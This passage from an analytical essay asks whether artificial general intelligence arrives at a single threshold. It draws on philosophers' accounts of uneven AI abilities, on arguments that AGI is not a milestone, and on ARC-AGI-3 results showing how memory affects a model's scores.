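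Chilson and Schwitzgebel think humans are a poor standard for judging intelligence because our abilities are an odd mix. We learn languages easily but reason badly about abstract propositions, and we can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. They call minds with abilities like ours "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman skill with mistakes that few humans would make.

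Researchers can alter a photograph in ways no person would notice and cause an image-recognition program to mislabel it completely. Later experiments showed that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, which weakens critics' claim that these errors prove the programs understand nothing. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody treats this as a sign that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's trouble with what users want doesn't negate its mathematical ability, though that ability doesn't guarantee competence at anything else.

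Under Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, a mind can be narrow by one choice of tasks and broad by another. Their account explains why new results don't end the dispute over AGI, and it helps explain how Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis could disagree so sharply about whether general intelligence exists.

But the lack of a neutral scale matters less when one system is at least as good as another at everything. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, so any weighting of the ten would put it at least level. We can therefore say that AI is becoming more generally intelligent, even if we can't say when it passes us. If AI continues to develop unevenly, there may never be a day when a machine thinks as well as a human, because it could go from worse than us at most things to better at most things while differing from us throughout. Chilson and Schwitzgebel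 cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who wait for AI to act just like us before they worry about superintelligence might be caught off guard.

### AGI without a visible break

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of ability brings sudden effects by itself. They contrasted AGI with the first nuclear weapons, whose arrival was unmistakable. An AI system changes the economy only as companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around those products, which can take decades.

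The aftermath of Huang's announcement fits this well, since the economy was the same the next day for people who thought AGI had arrived and people who thought it hadn't. Epoch's results suggest one reason. Work that meets 65% of the standard still needs someone to find and fix its faults, so most of the benefit comes only when the last faults are gone.

Adoption can be quick, though. Epoch began using a model to make its basic charts soon after one could do so reliably. AI companies can do the same with their own research, where they don't have to wait for customers or regulators. If AI has a sudden effect anywhere, it will probably be in that research, and the rest of the economy may be a poor place to look for early signs of it.

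### A missing piece

One could interpret all this as evidence against a single threshold. Machines have gained a very wide range of abilities, but at different times. GPT-4 knew almost as much as GPT-5 but scored zero for reasoning about new problems. Models could prove a famous theorem before they could produce an acceptable research graphic. If one capacity lay behind everything people can do, we might expect machines to gain these abilities together, and the world to change abruptly afterward.

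How much this counts against a threshold depends on whether machines already have the full set of abilities. In their online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that machines don't. They think the human step may have needed many factors at once. Machines have had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so gaining these may not affect them as it affected our ancestors. But machines lag behind early humans in other ways, such as long-term memory. Once a company supplies the last missing ability, its system might pull ahead of the others as humans pulled ahead of other animals. In terms of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, they think the scores may multiply rather than add, so that one low score could keep the total low.

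One result from ARC-AGI-3 gives this idea some support. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the games in two ways. In one, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it kept its own earlier reasoning, and software condensed the record when it grew too long. The scores, by how much reasoning the model was set to do, were as follows:

| Reasoning effort | Written notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
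|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns show the same model. At low effort, it failed most of the test with the weaker memory and passed nearly all of it with the better one. So a system can have almost everything a task requires and still do badly because it lacks one thing.

However, the games were all of one kind, and the model had to remember only what had happened in the current game. The lasting memory an employee builds up might have a smaller effect, or a much larger one. The notes were also a crude form of memory, and they got the model more than halfway when it did enough reasoning. If crude versions of every missing capability come first and bring part of the benefit, the last improvement will have less left to add.

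Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion is also difficult to disprove, because they say there could be a dozen candidates for the missing piece. If a company gives its models a good long-term memory and nothing dramatic happens, they can name another candidate. Their main conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone whether it arrived quickly or slowly, doesn't depend on the idea. They use it to argue against waiting, since a threshold might leave very little time to act after the first clear sign.

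Still, an experiment could tell the two interpretations apart for any proposed missing piece. Suppose a company finds a way for models to keep learning after training. It could put two copies of one model to work for several months on jobs like Epoch's, with the same corrections from staff, and let only one copy learn. If there is no threshold, the copy that learns should improve mainly on work that depends on experience, such as matching a house style, and should meet the staff standard on one task after another. If continual learning is the missing piece, that copy should improve on many unrelated tasks at about the same time, including new tasks on which it had received no corrections.

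The company should also try weaker versions of the same method. If there is a threshold, a method half as good at retaining lessons should bring almost none of the gain. Getting about half the gain would be evidence that learning on the job adds to a model's other abilities gradually.
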